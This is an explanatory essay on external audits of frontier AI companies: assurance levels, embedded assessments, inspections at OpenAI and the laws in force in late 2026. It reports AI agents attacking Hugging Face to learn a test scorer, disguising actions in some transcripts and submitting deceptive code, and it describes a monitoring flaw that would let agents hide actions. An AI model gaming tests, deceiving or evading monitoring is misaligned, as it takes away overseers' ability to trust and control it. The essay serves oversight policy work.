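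Documents and interviews are most useful together. OpenAI lists methodology reviews, in which outsiders assess how it evaluates and interprets risk, as one of its three main forms of external testing. Auditors can find a bad method through such a review, but not an incident that nobody recorded, which an engineer might mention in an interview.

Brundage, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and colleagues use these differences to define four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly reach conclusions about a particular system. At level 2, auditors must use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company. At levels 3 and 4, auditors make still fewer assumptions, and at level 4 they can rule out significant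 deception by the company.

The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible. By its account, no audit available today can rule out that a company is hiding something important, so an official who reads "independently audited" needs to ask at which level. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that would carry out the audits, but admitting that the best audits aren't yet possible is unlikely to help those organisations sell them.

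They also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. For instance, a finding that agents can't reach the weights would lapse when the company gives the agents new permissions.

### What a published test report should contain

Most people will see only the documents a developer publishes. STREAM, a standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025, sets out what those documents should include about tests of chemical and biological abilities. Developers who follow it explain which threat each test is relevant to, how they built and graded it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model and any human comparison group scored, and how the results affected their decisions.

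With that information, readers could answer many of the questions they need to ask about validity. For example, a report that explained how Anthropic's trial on acquiring biological weapons was scored would have shown them whether anyone could reach the danger threshold.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. It found gaps in all three, and the weak points included examples of test questions and full lists of elicitation conditions.

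A developer could follow STREAM fully and still leave out a test that went badly. The standard makes a report easier to check, but an auditor has to compare the report with the logs of every test the developer ran.

### GovAI's proposal for embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, evaluators usually work in the developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues, most of them at GovAI, published the most detailed design for one in September 2026.

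They recommend that audits start with monitoring, security controls and alignment in developers' internal use of AI. For monitoring, evaluators would check whether monitors cover the agents' important actions and recognise harmful ones, and whether somebody reviews the alarms in time. For security controls, evaluators would try to get agents out of their sandboxes and check whether agents hold passwords, data or computing power that their tasks don't require. For alignment, evaluators would examine training exercises that might reward bad behaviour, and ask staff whether today's methods will still work in three, six and twelve months.

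The minimum scope covers unsafe internal use thoroughly but leaves protection of model weights, and compliance with any future agreement to slow development, for later. That order makes sense for a first attempt, because METR's pilot had already shown that outsiders could test monitoring. But an assessment that follows the minimum scope should not reassure an official who is worried about theft.

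**Duration.** Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be present at AI companies continuously, as in US nuclear power, where the regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant. Companies change their models, tools and monitors so often that findings soon go out of date. A fixed schedule also gives a company time to tidy up before each visit, and a company that chooses when to invite evaluators may do so when it expects good results. Where a permanent presence isn't possible, Charnock and colleagues recommend regular visits, plus extra ones after serious incidents or major changes.

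Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings that are merely embarrassing, and the evaluators would state whether the removals affect their conclusions. The developer would then publish which recommendations it accepts and when it will carry them out.

Charnock and colleagues discuss the option of an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learns that the assessment took place. This might persuade reluctant companies to take part. If companies used the clause only for bad findings, a missing report would be a warning, but readers wouldn't learn which danger the evaluators had found or how to guard against it. Charnock and colleagues rightly conclude that developers shouldn't be able to block publication.

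Under the proposed escalation procedure, evaluators would take findings first to a senior employee responsible for safety, and serious or unresolved ones to the board or another oversight body. In exceptional cases, they would eventually be able to go to the government. METR's public account of its Anthropic pilot describes no such procedure. Anthropic fixed one serious bug in less than 24 hours, so escalation wasn't needed, but it would have been if Anthropic had refused to fix it. Charnock and colleagues don't work out which findings should trigger escalation, so it is probably the least finished part of the design. One option would be to name the triggers by scenario, such as evidence that an unmonitored agent could copy the weights.

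### Two investigations at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research carried out two separate inspections at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, under different terms.

The better documented investigation examined the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days on OpenAI's premises between 29 July and 16 August, rather than the two originally planned. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

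The extra days gave the investigators much more complete evidence. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' work, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators noted that these were incomplete, it supplied a second set of 1,196 more-or-less overlapping transcripts, from a search for any agent that had used the main message board. The investigators checked this set by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that their transcripts covered slightly over 90% of what agents had done there, which meant readers did not have to take OpenAI's selection on trust.

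The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had closed off to its own researchers too.

This was enough to establish things that no test of a finished model could have. The agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers, and they disguised actions in about 7% of the transcripts. An auditor who relied on such transcripts without checking them could therefore be misled by the agents as well as by the company.

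There were too many records for the investigators to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents for much of the reading. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes that they noticed only later, and one of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent's code submission was malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that it lied, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

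The six-day investigation produced good evidence about what happened but little about whether it could happen again. Its scope excluded several questions, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes would work. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation should trace the causes and assess the fixes, which could take weeks or months.

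The other inspection looked at OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents from 21 July to 11 August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The researchers were accompanied on site by OpenAI employees and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.

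OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was made public on 22 October, more than two months after the work ended. The summary described the system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI says it has since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

The publication terms also differed, though OpenAI could remove confidential information in both cases. In the Hugging Face investigation, the evaluators could say whether OpenAI had removed anything important that they couldn't describe, and they reported that it hadn't. In the monitoring review, the reviewers couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Readers can therefore trust the Hugging Face report more, even though the monitoring reviewers had deeper access to OpenAI's systems.

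### Independence beyond money

An auditor who refuses payment may still depend on the company for future access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge knowing that a report could discourage developers from letting outsiders investigate. They say this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

Anthropic, which began giving a METR team employee-like access in October 2026, says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues go further, calling for auditors to disclose all financial ties, companies to use standard terms so that they can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and people to wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want ways to pay auditors that don't make them depend on the company they audit. These rules deal well with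 conflicts over money and jobs but do less about auditors' fear of losing access, which a law or a long contract could reduce.

Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk. This became the subject of a public dispute in early October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, gives both sides' accounts.

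The researchers say the stated reasons were pretexts. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, wrote that OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a post in which he said that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

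OpenAI says all three broke its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it refers to a thorough investigation and "a significant breach of trust". OpenAI denies that it dismisses anyone for raising concerns. It also agreed with the researchers that it should keep working with outside assessors and preserve the ability to monitor its models. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

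These statements don't settle who is right. Either way, auditors learn less from interviews if employees think they could be fired for talking to them. An audit contract could help by specifying what staff may share and protecting those who stay within those limits.

The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to break with METR. Instead, on 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four research organisations: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for models that try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo says it may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

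Those limits are substantial, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which employees Apollo can interview. METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the terms the article reports come from the companies' own announcements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they have less access than the employee-like access Sam Altman promised in September.

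Both reactions seem fair. Apollo may well find out whether the models it can examine behave deceptively, but it is less likely to learn what worries the employees OpenAI doesn't select.

### Whether companies act on the findings

An audit reduces risk only if somebody responds to it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* collected 1,120 findings about frontier models from 449 outside reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks, and 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

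For 154 of those 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific, proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and linked to the finding. Governments had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

Companies may have fixed some of the 86% of problems without announcing it, or announced a fix without crediting whoever found the fault. The study measures what outsiders can verify, and Stephen Casper, who co-wrote it, also worked on both the GovAI and AVERI proposals for stronger audits. Still, an official who can't verify a fix, such as OpenAI's patches after the monitoring review, has little reason to lower an estimate of risk because of it. A return visit to repeat the original attack would add little to the cost of most audits.

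### Security, cost and a shortage of auditors

AI companies worry that evaluators will take their secrets to rivals. Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can keep evaluators on company devices, log their activity and require a waiting period before they join a competitor. Similarly, certain senior bank examiners in the US must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. An evaluator under such a rule could be less of a risk than an employee who is free to join a competitor at any time. Testing from outside also carries security risks, because the developer has to send login details or expose sensitive systems over the internet.

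The legal risk that audits create for developers is harder to remove. Courts can order companies to hand over audit findings, as one did when it made the bank Capital One produce a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will largely have to bear this risk, since an audit that couldn't uncover wrongdoing would be pointless. While audits are voluntary, only developers that agree to them face this risk. Requiring audits of every developer would at least remove that unfairness.

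Cost is a weaker objection, because an assessment that prevented one incident like the one behind the Hugging Face investigation could save enough to pay for many others. That investigation used a lot of computing, and staff had to answer questions during a crisis, but OpenAI said that the incident itself caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The shortage of qualified people is the most serious practical limit on audits. If five developers each hosted a team the size of Apollo's for each of GovAI's three areas, they would need 90 evaluators. Few organisations can do this work, and those that can would have to take people off pre-release tests. METR has already worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any blind spot in its methods could affect assessments of both. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting new auditors and creating a body to check auditors' work, which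 would eventually help. Until then, governments and developers have to choose which scenarios the few available people should investigate.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to linking outside scrutiny to specific risks. Its signatories must write scenarios for its four compulsory risks and have qualified independent evaluators test their models. But the duty to use outsiders covers model tests, so an evaluator could fulfil it without checking whether the company's internal monitors were switched on.

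California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. The law doesn't require an outside audit. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own practices while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. It adds that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models and companies.

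Illinois's SB 315 goes further on audits. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply. Because this is a compliance audit, it will examine weight theft or unreported incidents in depth only if the law or the developer's framework sets requirements for them that are specific enough to check.

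New York has adopted a framework similar to California's, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI describes it as an agreement to independent assessments of its safety controls. Neither description specifies which harms the controls have to prevent, so a company could keep the pledge by inviting an auditor to examine only its controls against a minor harm.
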